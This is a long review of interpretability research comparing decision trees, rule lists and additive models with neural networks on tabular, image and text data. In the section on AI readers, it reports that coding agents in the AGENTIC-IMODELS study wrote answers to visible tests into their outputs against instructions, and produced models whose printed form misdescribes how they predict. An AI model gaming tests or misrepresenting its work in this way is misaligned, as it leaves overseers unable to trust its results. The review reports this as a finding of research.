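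Correct answers do not always indicate understanding either. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) asked 50 people to work out which action a tree would choose in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and then to rate how much they trusted it. In one worked example, feature 13 is 6.81 (above 0.81), feature 7 is 0.00 (below 1.97) and feature 11 is 11.71 (below 20.08), so the tree chooses action 7. The features are unnamed outputs of a neural network, so someone could get every question right without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man was chasing a pellet or running from a ghost.

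Seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Participants who could see the workings of a small model were better at predicting its output but worse at spotting and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. The models were simple weighted sums, and trees might give different results, but the experiments suggest that people who score well on comprehension questions may still oversee a model poorly.

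The successes have come from people who knew the subject and looked for oddities. In the diabetes study, the tree classified some patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had a fungal nail infection or one of several other unrelated diagnoses. A physician knew of no link between these conditions and diabetes, and suggested that patients with these diagnoses had recently seen a doctor, who could have advised them on avoiding diabetes. The records fitted this explanation, since patients in this group with no previous visit had a higher risk than those with one. The problem would not have been visible in a standard ranking of the forest's features, because none of these diagnoses was in the top 40.

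The tree for the pole-balancing controller also showed that the controller's actions depended on the cart's position, although only the motion of the cart and pole should matter. Bastani and colleagues traced this to a simulator that always started the cart in a similar place, and warned that the controller might fail if the cart started elsewhere.

### Tests that make no difference

Unnecessary tests, like the one on speed in the warehouse robot's last rule, can mislead a reader who follows a path correctly. Suppose another robot has this tree:

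```
person within 2 m?
├─ yes: stop
└─ no:  motor above 60 °C?
        ├─ yes: stop
        └─ no:  proceed
```

An overheated motor is enough to stop the robot, but the tree's path for this case also includes an unnecessary test for people: "if nobody is within 2 metres and the motor is above 60 °C, stop". A technician who saw only this rule might conclude that the robot keeps driving with a hot motor when somebody is near. Testing the motor first would instead put an unnecessary motor test on the other "stop" path. If a tree checks ten separate reasons to stop one after another, its longest path to "stop" has ten tests, nine of them unnecessary.

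Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that even the smallest possible tree for a task can contain unnecessary tests. They also found such tests in trees from several learning programs and in published examples, including some from textbooks. One tree, produced by software that searches for optimal sparse trees, had a path with five tests, but two were enough to determine the answer, which was the same for all eight combinations of the other three features' values. Izza and colleagues argue that decision trees should not be called interpretable if the word means having short explanations. They are particularly concerned about medicine, where an irrelevant condition in an explanation could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

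A program can easily repair this defect by removing one test from the path and checking whether the remaining tests could now lead to a leaf with a different answer. If they could, it puts the test back. It then repeats this for each of the other tests. In the robot's tree, removing the test for people leaves "motor above 60 °C", which can lead only to "stop", so the program leaves out the test for people. Removing the motor test as well would allow "proceed", so the program keeps it. According to *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), shortening every path in a tree this way takes time proportional to at most the cube of the tree's size, and in practice it is almost instant.

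This weakens the argument that trees are not interpretable. The long rule is true, and software can shorten it without approximation. But some paths can be shortened in more than one way, so a short rule may be one of several correct explanations. An operator's screen could show the short rule by default and keep the full path available for anyone auditing the tree.

### Leaves that are often wrong

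A path also doesn't show how often its prediction is right. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek, 2024) gives an example from the COMPAS data on reoffending. One leaf of its tree predicts that defendants under 23 with up to three prior offences will reoffend within two years. This was right for 60% of new cases, so a judge who treated the leaf as a rule would often be wrong.

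A tree can be accurate overall and still have such leaves. On another dataset, Nemecek and colleagues compared two trees with similar overall accuracy. The worst leaf was right for 57.1% of new cases in a tree built by CART, and for 86.5% in their own tree. Their program searches for the tree whose worst leaf is as accurate as possible on the training data. It limits trees to a depth of four, so that each fits on a sheet of A4, and requires at least 50 training cases in each leaf.

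Pursuing this goal can reduce overall accuracy somewhat. On the COMPAS data, their tree scored just under 65%, compared with just under 67% for CART and just over 68% for a well-tuned ensemble of boosted trees. Adding a separate ensemble inside each leaf raised accuracy to close to 68%, but some predictions then come from a model that nobody can read. Across their benchmark, these combined models were at most 2.76 percentage points less accurate than the boosted trees.

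A later version of the paper, *Improving the Usefulness of Decision Trees as Explanations*, replaces "validity" with "usefulness" in its title. "Usefulness" describes the problem better, because the weak COMPAS leaf describes exactly what the tree does but predicts poorly what defendants do. A tree that people will consult should therefore show, next to each leaf, the leaf's accuracy on new cases and the number of cases it is based on.

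### Following one decision or knowing the procedure

The experiments mostly asked people to follow a model through a few cases. Barnett's essay *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* distinguishes this from a more demanding kind of understanding. "Decision simulatability" is essentially Lipton's standard, that a person can step through the model for any input. A model has "theory simulatability" if a person can study its description for a few hours and then, without the description, run the model on new inputs using only a pen and blank paper.

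Barnett worries that the first standard excludes every model that is better than people at its task. If a person could work through a strong game-playing program in a reasonable time, that person could play just as well. The second standard allows any amount of time and paper. A person can learn in an afternoon how the program searches through possible moves, and could then carry out the search by hand, even if a single move took years. One commenter disputes Barnett's claim about the first standard, because training might discover a very simple rule that no person had thought of, which would be both better than human judgement and easy to follow.

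A large neural network fails the second standard because nobody can memorise its weights. Other commenters reply that a large decision tree fails for the same reason, and one adds that a hard task such as recognising images will produce only large trees. Barnett accepts that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones. Another commenter argues that networks pass if the person may keep the training data, since anyone can learn the training procedure and repeat it. Barnett answers that this makes only the training transparent. Similarly, someone who knows exactly how CART works still doesn't know what a particular CART tree has learned.

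The asthma rule shows why the difference matters. A doctor who followed one patient without asthma through the rules could have checked every step and never seen the fault. To find it, someone had to look at the whole model, or at least at the parts that applied to other patients. Räz discusses a similar criterion from the philosophy of science, which says that people grasp a model to the extent that they can anticipate its behaviour without calculating.

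Even when a tree has ten thousand leaves and nobody could memorise it, a program can search it and list every path on which asthma leads to a lower risk. This gives an auditor an exact answer, but only if the auditor thinks to ask about asthma. The researchers of the 1990s came across that rule by reading.

Barnett also describes a compromise by Wu and colleagues, who train a neural network with a penalty that grows with the size of the tree needed to imitate it. A fairly small tree can then approximate the network. A commenter asks what happens if something goes wrong in the 10 to 15% of cases where the tree's output differs from the network's. Barnett has no good answer, and hopes mainly that such training would make networks easier to inspect by other means.

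### When the reader is an AI

Language models now do part of this reading, because agents that analyse data fit and interpret models without a person at each step. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how interpretable a fitted model is to a language model. Each test starts with artificial data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise. A program fits a model to the data and prints it, for instance as y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. A language model, usually GPT-4o, receives only this printed form and a question, such as what the model predicts for x₀ = 2 when the other features are zero. The correct answer is 5.97. Other questions are about which feature matters most, or which input would produce a given output. The score is the share of tests that the language model passes.

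Singh and colleagues then had coding agents repeatedly rewrite the program that fits and prints the model, to raise both this score and the model's accuracy on 65 real datasets. The agents could see 43 of the 200 tests, and the researchers used the other 157 to check the results. On those 157 tests, the neural network TabPFN scored 0.17, ordinary linear regression 0.69 and a tree with four leaves 0.71. HingeEBM, one of the models the agents invented, also scored 0.71 and predicted almost as well as TabPFN.

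HingeEBM achieves this partly by printing a simple equation but not the second model that can correct the equation's predictions. In one demonstration, the true effect of a feature had a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below zero, but the printed equation gave a slope of 1.54 everywhere. For a value of −2, a reader would calculate a contribution of about −3.1, when the true one was −0.6. The hidden model captured the change in slope at zero. The printout was also headed "Ridge Regression", which is not the method HingeEBM uses. Several of the other top models also display a simple formula while something more complex makes the predictions.

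Some of the agents' models included answers to the 43 visible tests in their printed forms, although the instructions forbade it. These models scored lower on the hidden tests. Hidden tests can catch memorised answers, but HingeEBM scored high on them. A language model that answers the questions correctly may be relying on a description that is only roughly true of the model it describes.

The score also depends on which language model is the reader. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o, the scores of TabPFN and one standard additive model fell to about zero. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often correctly declined to answer when the printed form lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. The two readers still ranked models similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. The new models also raised data-analysis agents' average marks on a benchmark of 13 research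 questions by 8% to 73%, although GPT-4o gave the marks.

None of this shows that people would find the same models easy to read. Singh and colleagues leave that question open, as does *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which used language models to judge how easy it was to understand decision trees for video streaming.

Unlike a human, an AI can go through a thousand leaves without tiring, and if it can run code, it can calculate any model's output exactly, including a neural network's. Its correct answers about single predictions are therefore weak evidence of how interpretable a model is. The more valuable skill is recognising that a rule like the one about asthma makes no medical sense, and language models' training on medical text may help them do this. Lengerich and colleagues (2023) have already used language models to look for surprising patterns in additive models and suggest repairs.

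If an AI reads the tree and the people in charge read only its summary, they are relying on a post-hoc explanation, which can be wrong in the same ways as any other. They can check a specific claim in the summary against the tree itself, as long as the printed tree is the one that makes the decisions. The simplest way to ensure this is to have the system calculate its predictions only from the printed form.

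## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up on tabular data?

A hospital that replaces an accurate model with an interpretable one may catch a fault like the asthma rule, but it may also misjudge more patients. Researchers disagree about how often hospitals face this trade-off. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns already have a meaning. She writes that once an analyst has prepared the features of such data properly, rule lists and logistic regression often do about as well as neural networks and tree ensembles.

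Rudin wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions because an opaque model that is no more accurate has only drawbacks. One drawback is that post-hoc explanations are unreliable. An explanation that almost always gives the same output as the model may still rely on different features. People also struggle to combine an opaque score with facts that the score leaves out. The COMPAS reoffending score, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

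Rudin suggests a legal rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main example is a list of three rules and a default, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

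1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS produced this list using records from Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list with the lowest sum of error and a penalty for each rule, much as optimal tree programs penalise each leaf, and it found the best one in under a minute. Anyone can apply the list and see its oddities. For example, it predicts arrest for a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences but no arrest for a 19-year-old woman with the same record.

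*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that, over ten rounds of testing on held-out cases, CORELS lists predicted reoffending with an average accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. A medium or high COMPAS score counted as a prediction of reoffending. Both figures had a standard deviation of almost two points, so the half-point difference means little. The two methods also made similar errors. Both wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones, so making the rules readable did not remove that disparity.

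The result suggests that courts gain no accuracy from a secret formula, but it doesn't test whether a more complex model would do better. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin herself thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The boosted trees that Nemecek and colleagues fitted to COMPAS data were just over 68% accurate. If the two studies are comparable, the three rules are one or two percentage points less accurate.

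Two other cases in Rudin's paper test complexity more directly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her co-workers instead entered an additive model, which gave up no accuracy and won a prize. Earlier, she had helped to predict failures in New York City's power grid, where different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors and false assumptions in the data, and building better features. A benchmark with fixed tables can't measure these gains, because nobody revises the data.

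### Why a simple model may be among the best

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. It rests on the Rashomon set, which contains all the models in a class whose error is within a small margin of the lowest:

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models, f* is the best model in it and ε is the margin. If the best model is wrong on 32% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong on at most 33%. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Babbar and colleagues use a version for trees that limits the depth and includes the penalty for leaves in the error.

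Simple models are a small part of F, but they are spread throughout it, as whole numbers are spread along the number line. A tiny Rashomon set may therefore contain no simple model, but a large one whose members differ widely probably does, just as any interval longer than 1 contains a whole number. Rudin suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, because very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same dataset.

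Noise in the outcomes tends to enlarge the Rashomon set. Noise means whatever the features can't predict, such as whether the police happen to catch someone. Suppose that with perfect labels a complex model would be wrong on 2% of cases and a rule list on 8%, a gap of six points. If 30% of the labels are then flipped at random, each flip turns a right answer into a mistake or vice versa, so an error rate of e becomes 0.7e + 0.3(1 − e), or 0.3 + 0.4e. The two error rates become 30.8% and 33.2%, a gap of only 2.4 points. With a margin of three points, the flips bring the rule list into the Rashomon set.

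*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova et al., 2023) describes another effect, which depends on how people train models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next, so complex models overfit more. Analysts who check their models on held-out data therefore tend to choose a simpler class of models, and near-best models make up a larger share of that class. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) uses this effect to explain why so many real datasets have many good models of varying complexity.

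The argument shows only that an accurate simple model is likely to exist, provided that the near-best models are varied and simple models can approximate some of them. Finding one can take a lot of computation and expert knowledge. The amount of accuracy given up also depends on which model is used for comparison. In 2018 Rudin suggested measuring the margin from the accuracy of boosted trees. Stronger models now exist, so a rule list that was within the margin then may be outside it today.

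A large Rashomon set also has a drawback, because its models can make different predictions for the same person. Two models that are each right for 66% of people can disagree about up to 68% of them if they make mistakes on different people. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model they find easiest to read, though she notes that other researchers disagree. A defendant might reasonably object that the choice between two equally accurate models decided the case.

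### Many trees or one tree

The most widely used comparison of methods for tables is TabArena. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, chose 51 real datasets from 1,053 candidates and rated each method by Elo, a system borrowed from chess. A lead of 400 points means that a method should win 91% of head-to-head comparisons, and a random forest with default settings scores 1,000 by definition. Ratings shift as new methods join, so only numbers from the same list are comparable. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the list of June 2026, which includes:

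| Method | Kind of model | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Tabular foundation model | 1,673 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,433 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Additive model | 1,272 |
| Random forest (tuned) | Tree ensemble | 1,171 |
| Linear or logistic regression | Weighted sum | 962 |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the additive model in about 72% of comparisons, and TabPFN-3 should beat it in about 91%. But the additive model outranks the tuned random forest, which is much harder to read. The top ratings have since risen. In September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) rated the new version at 1,866 and TabPFN-3 at 1,631. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists another foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, at 1,957.

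Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, but not by how much. To measure that, Erickson and colleagues calculate the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than a given method's. In 2025 the average gap was 8.3% for LightGBM, 14.4% for the additive model and 30.6% for linear models. On a dataset where the additive model had an AUC of 0.900, gaps of this size would put LightGBM at about 0.907 and the best method at about 0.914. Many users would accept that loss in return for curves they can inspect. However, these figures are for blends of several tuned versions, and a single tuned additive model had a slightly larger gap of 15.0%.

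None of these results is for a single decision tree, because TabArena's 2025 list didn't include one. The evidence for the common claim that trees are excellent for tabular data comes from ensembles such as LightGBM, which typically add up hundreds of trees, so it doesn't show that one readable tree does well.

Yakushev and colleagues fill part of the gap by running single trees on the 17 smallest TabArena datasets. The table below gives results for six of these datasets. The first three rows show AUC (higher is better), and the last three show the typical size of the error (lower is better).

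| Dataset | Tuned CART tree | Tree built by a language model | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | TabPFN v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 0.698 | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.742 |
| Fitness club | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.814 | 0.824 |
| Marketing campaign | 0.799 | 0.820 | 0.907 | 0.919 |
| Concrete strength | 7.65 | 7.28 | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| Aerofoil noise | 2.99 | 2.96 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| Insurance costs | 4,494 | 4,440 | 4,580 | 4,717 |

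XGBoost beat the tuned CART tree on 16 of the 17 datasets. On the other, insurance costs, the difference was smaller than the uncertainty. Across the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the average AUC was 0.778 for CART, 0.793 for the language model's trees, 0.839 for XGBoost and 0.844 for TabPFN v2. These CART trees were already too large for most readers to follow, and smaller ones would probably have done worse. Optimal search is unlikely to close this gap.

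Singh and colleagues found a similar trade-off among existing methods. They ranked methods by prediction error on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). TabPFN's average rank was 0.16, while the standard models that a language model could read most easily had ranks between 0.60 and 0.82.

*Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 methods, including three foundation models, on 142 datasets. Some datasets required predictions for groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. The foundation models led or were competitive on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but tree ensembles and ordinary neural networks did better on larger tables and on datasets with new groups. Those methods are opaque too, so the finding is of little help to anyone who wants a readable model.

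### Effects that add up

A single tree does badly partly because many effects in the world simply add up. Suppose a robot needs 2 metres to brake, plus 1 metre if the floor is wet and 2 metres if its load is heavy. As a tree, this becomes:

```
floor wet?
├─ yes: load heavy?
│       ├─ yes: 5 m
│       └─ no:  3 m
└─ no:  load heavy?
        ├─ yes: 4 m
        └─ no:  2 m
```

The same split on load appears in both branches, although a heavy load adds 2 metres either way. A third effect, such as worn tyres, would need four more splits, one at each leaf. Ten such effects can take 1,023 splits and 1,024 leaves. An additive model needs only 11 numbers, one for each effect and one for the basic distance. It is also easier to read, since readers of the tree have to compare leaves to see that a heavy load always adds 2 metres.

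The repetition also wastes data. Suppose engineers have logged 10,240 stops, spread evenly over the 1,024 combinations. Each leaf then averages only ten stops. The additive model estimates the effect of a wet floor from the whole log, comparing 5,120 stops on wet floors with 5,120 on dry ones. Random variation between stops would make the tree's typical error about ten times as large as the additive model's.

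Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) prove in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models* that if s features each contribute a smooth curve and there are n cases, a tree's expected squared error can't shrink faster than n^(−2/(s+2)). With enough data, the best methods for additive effects reach n^(−2/3) however many features there are, so halving their error takes about 2.8 times as much data. A tree at its best possible rate needs the same increase when one feature matters, but 64 times as much data when ten do.

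The bound arises because each leaf averages only its own cases and ignores information in the other leaves about the same feature. Greedy search isn't the cause, since the bound holds even when someone who knows the true function chooses the splits. However, the proof assumes that one set of cases determines the splits and another determines the averages, whereas CART normally uses the same cases for both. Tan and colleagues mention hierarchical shrinkage as one remedy, which pulls each leaf's prediction towards the averages of the larger groups above it.

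Boosting avoids much of the problem because it adds trees together. One small tree can account for the wet floor and another for the load, so neither has to repeat the other's splits. The Explainable Boosting Machine in the TabArena list applies boosting to many small trees that each use one feature. It adds up the trees for each feature into a single curve and includes some terms for pairs of features. People can inspect the resulting model, which keeps much of the accuracy of boosting.

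### What decides the cost

A designer can measure how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up on a particular table by comparing it with an opaque model, and then decide whether the difference matters. Rudin accepts opaque models as benchmarks during development, and a model like TabPFN-3 needs no tuning and takes only seconds per thousand rows.

The gap is usually small when outcomes are noisy. No model can predict re-arrest or blood donation very well from a few columns, so the best model can't be much more accurate than a simple one. The gap is larger for concrete strength and aerofoil noise, which come from physical tests in which the features largely determine the result. A flexible model can learn fine detail in this data that a short tree can't represent. On both datasets, XGBoost's error was at most slightly more than half the tuned tree's.

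The loss in accuracy also depends on how many features are useful and how they combine. In the re-arrest data, age and prior offences provide most of the predictive information, and three rules can capture it. If dozens of features each contribute a little, a short tree must omit most of them, so a scoring system or an additive model is a better choice. Caruana and his co-workers' additive model of pneumonia risk slightly outperformed a random forest. A large loss is most likely when many features matter and the effect of each depends on several others, because no short tree or set of separate curves can describe that pattern.

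How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up also depends on whether the columns mean anything to a reader. One TabArena dataset describes molecules with more than 1,700 numerical features. A short tree that used three of them would be easy to follow, but a reader might learn almost nothing about chemistry from it. Analysts can sometimes build better columns, as Rudin's group did for the power grid, and a simple model may then be enough. Rudin agrees that deep learning has a major accuracy advantage on images.

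## Why do trees do badly on images, sound and raw text?

Neural networks outperform trees on sound and raw text as well as images, for four main reasons. These are easiest to see in MNIST, a 1990s dataset of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so as a row in a table it gives a tree 784 features to split on.

### A single pixel means little

A tree of depth 10 tests at most 10 of the 784 pixels in any one image. Ten tests would be enough for the warehouse robot, because distance alone can be reason to stop. But no single pixel is enough, or nearly enough, to tell a 3 from an 8. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) write that neural networks can decide reliably by combining a very large number of weak regularities in the data.

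Suppose a question has two possible answers and 784 independent clues, each of which points to the right answer 55% of the time. A majority vote of all the clues is right more than 99% of the time, while a tree path that tests only ten is right about 62% of the time at best. Real pixels aren't independent, and a tree can pick the most informative ones, but it still ignores most of the evidence. The problem is worse for sound, because at 16,000 measurements per second, ten tests cover less than a thousandth of a second.

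### Objects move

A person hardly notices if a handwritten 7 moves three pixels to the right, but every split in the tree now tests a different part of the digit. The tree therefore needs separate splits to recognise a 7 in each position, and training images of a 7 in each position to learn them from.

Convolutional networks, a common design for images, avoid this problem. They slide a small filter, such as a 5 by 5 grid of weights, across the image and calculate the same weighted sum at every position. A filter of this size fits in 576 positions on an MNIST image, so 25 weights can detect a certain kind of stroke at any of them. A pooling step then keeps only the largest result in each small neighbourhood, which makes small shifts matter less, and later layers apply further filters to these results. Networks without sliding filters have to learn edges and textures without this help, and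 *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) notes that they usually need more weights and data to do as well.

Sound and text shift too. If a speaker starts a word a hundredth of a second later, every measurement in a recording sampled 16,000 times a second moves 160 places. If a writer adds "Yesterday" to the start of a sentence, a split that tests whether the fifth word is "not" now tests what was the fourth word.

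### The data run out

A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so an even spread would leave about 59 in each leaf. At depth 16 there would be more leaves than images. In a deep tree, the splits just above the leaves therefore rest on very few examples and tend to overfit. Frosst and Hinton point out that the training set has to grow exponentially with the depth of the tree to prevent this. In a neural network, every training image can help adjust the same weights.

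Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who surveyed models that combine trees and networks, add that an ordinary tree cannot recover after sending an input down the wrong branch. If a smudge changes the result of the first test, the image goes to the wrong half of the tree, and no later test can send it back.

### Some functions need enormous trees

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The robot with two brakes was a two-bit example, and a tree needed four leaves for it. For 20 bits, a tree needs 2²⁰ (1,048,576) leaves.

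*On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling* (Gan, Galanti and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that a tree computing the parity of a 20-bit string must test all 20 bits on every path. If a path reached a leaf after fewer tests, at least one bit would be untested. Flipping that bit would change the parity but not the path, so the leaf would be wrong for one of the two strings. A tree with 20 splits on every path has 2²⁰ leaves, and a better search can't find a smaller one because the proof covers every possible tree. Yet a person can find the parity by starting at "even" and switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1.

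Parity can also appear in ordinary language. In one kind of puzzle, Delbert tells the truth, Delfina says that Delbert lies, Antwan says that Delfina tells the truth, and so on. Each "lies" reverses the answer and each "tells the truth" preserves it, so the last speaker is honest only if the number of "lies" is even. With 20 such statements, a tree that tests one statement at a time needs over a million leaves.

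### Ordinary trees on handwritten digits

Results on MNIST show how much depth helps a tree, though they are now mostly of historical interest because the dataset has long been an easy test for neural networks. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, fitted CART trees of various depths to the digits and compared them with a convolutional network that classified 99.25% of test images correctly.

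| Maximum depth | Maximum number of leaves | Tree trained on the labels | Tree trained to imitate the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| 8 | 256 | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 84.5% | 86.6% |
| No limit | No limit | 87.4% | 88.3% |

Liu and colleagues consider trees deeper than 10 levels extremely hard for people to understand. When limited to 10 levels, the tree trained on the labels makes about 20 times as many mistakes as the network. Removing the limit raises its accuracy by only about three percentage points, as one would expect if the tree runs out of data to split.

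The last column shows the effect of distillation, which means training a simpler model to imitate a stronger one. A label records only that an image is a 7, but the network scores all ten digits, so a 7 that looks rather like a 1 also gets a fairly high score for 1. Liu and colleagues fitted each tree to all ten scores and took the digit with the highest predicted score as its answer. This helped at every depth, but by a few points at most.

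The idea goes back to the 1990s. Li and colleagues describe TREPAN, a program by Craven and Shavlik that used a network to label artificial examples, so that the tree had enough examples at each split. This deals with the shortage of data but not with the other three causes.

Ensembles do much better on MNIST than single trees. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy of 86.0% for a single CART tree, 94.2% for a random forest and 97.7% for XGBoost's boosted trees. Together, the trees in an ensemble can test far more pixels than one tree can, and their individual errors partly cancel out.

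### Soft trees

Frosst and Hinton kept a single tree but changed its splits. An ordinary split sends an image entirely to one side. In their soft tree, each split divides the image's weight between both sides. It first calculates a weighted sum of all 784 pixels, w·x + b, where x is the image, w is a learned filter with one weight for each pixel, and b is a constant. The share that goes right is

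p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

A sum of 0 divides the weight evenly, while a sum of 2.2 sends 90% of it to the right. If the next split on that side sends 80% of its share to the right, the leaf there gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the weight and the leaf beside it gets 18%. The leaves on the left of the first split share the remaining 10%. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits.

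Because a small change to a filter changes these shares only slightly, the program can improve all the splits together in small steps, as it would train a network, whereas greedy methods settle one split at a time. Frosst and Hinton also added a penalty during training that encouraged each split to use both of its branches. Without it, some splits sent almost everything down one branch and stopped improving.

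A trained soft tree can answer by averaging the probabilities of all its leaves according to their weights, or by using only the leaf with the most weight. Averaging was slightly more accurate, but explaining an averaged answer requires every filter in the tree. Frosst and Hinton therefore used the single leaf, because the filters along one path are enough to explain its answer.

Their depth-8 tree reached at most 94.45% when they trained it on the labels, and it reached 96.76% when they trained it on a mixture of the labels and a convolutional network's predictions. The network scored 99.21%, so distillation closed about half of the gap. Distillation closed less of the gap on a table of measurements of printed capital letters, where a soft tree rose from 78.0% to 81.0% but the group of networks it imitated scored 95.9%.

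The filters are harder to read than thresholds. A path of eight ordinary splits contains eight pixels and eight thresholds, while a path of eight soft splits contains 6,272 pixel weights. People can view each filter as a picture, and some make sense. At one split where only 3 and 8 remained likely, the filter responded to the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. A split near the root separates whole groups of digits, so its picture is usually harder to describe. Positive and negative weights can also cancel, so very different images can produce the same sum. Frosst and Hinton reply that each filter at least applies directly to the image, whereas a unit deep in a network depends on layers of other units.

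Later soft trees are more accurate but contain even more numbers. Without distillation, Bertsimas and colleagues reached 98.6% accuracy with weighted sums of pixels at the splits and 98.9% with small convolutional filters. The leaves of these trees also calculate weighted sums, one for each digit. Even at depth four, with only 15 splits and 16 leaves, the version without filters averaged 97.6%, but it contains about 137,000 weights. A one-page drawing of this tree could show its splits and leaves but would omit nearly all the weights that determine its answers.

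A tree's performance seems to depend more on what each split can detect than on the number of splits. *End-to-end Learning of Deterministic Decision Trees* (2017) reports 98.2% for a tree with at most ten leaves and a small convolutional network at each split, though such a tree still needs those networks to run.

### Colour photographs

The digits in MNIST are roughly centred and similar in size, which makes the dataset unusually easy for trees. CIFAR-10 is harder. It contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes that include cats, ships and lorries. The cats face different ways, vary in colour and appear against different backgrounds.

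Bertsimas and colleagues found that their convolutional trees did significantly better than CART, random forests and XGBoost on CIFAR-10, but they acknowledge that the results were not comparable to those of deep learning. They suggest that the task needs several convolutional layers, each working on the previous layer's output, but each split in their trees has only one. The small convolutional network in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* reached nearly 75% accuracy after ten passes through the training data, and much larger networks do far better.

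Many reported results for trees on photographs also depend on features designed beforehand. In *To Boost or not to Boost* (2021), the trees for CIFAR-10 used, instead of raw pixels, 2,912 filters that compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. Even with these filters, single trees often overfitted as they grew, while boosted trees with the same total number of leaves generalised much better.

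The gap is smaller on some narrower tasks. *On the rate of convergence of image classifiers* (2020) compared methods for telling cars from ships in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The random forest's error was only 1.4 times that of the convolutional network. But the experiment used 10,000 of the 12,000 images for testing, which left the network little data to learn from.

### Every ReLU network is also a tree

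Some papers say that neural networks are decision trees. This is true of a large class of networks in a precise sense, but it doesn't make them readable.

A ReLU unit, which replaces a negative sum with zero, is either "on", when it passes on the sum, or "off", when it passes on zero. Suppose a network for the warehouse robot has two units, max(0, 0.8v − 0.3d + 0.1) and max(0, v − 1), and its output is the first plus twice the second. A tree can test which units are on and then apply the formula that remains:

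```
0.8v − 0.3d + 0.1 > 0?
├─ yes: v − 1 > 0?
│       ├─ yes: output 2.8v − 0.3d − 1.9
│       └─ no:  output 0.8v − 0.3d + 0.1
└─ no:  v − 1 > 0?
        ├─ yes: output 2v − 2
        └─ no:  output 0
```

At v = 2 and d = 4, the network's output is 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5, and the first leaf gives the same number. The method also works with more layers. Once the tree has established which units in the first layer are on, each unit in the second layer is a weighted sum of the original inputs, and the tree can test that sum next. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one in which information flows only from input to output) has an exactly equivalent tree. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends the conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks and provides a program that performs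 it.

The tree has one level for each unit, so every extra unit can double the number of leaves. Five units give up to 32 leaves, and 100 units give up to about 10³⁰. Many combinations of on and off can't occur for any input, which reduces the number of leaves, but often not by enough to help. According to bounds in *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020), a network with two inputs and three layers of ten units can have more than 34,000 regions, each with its own formula.

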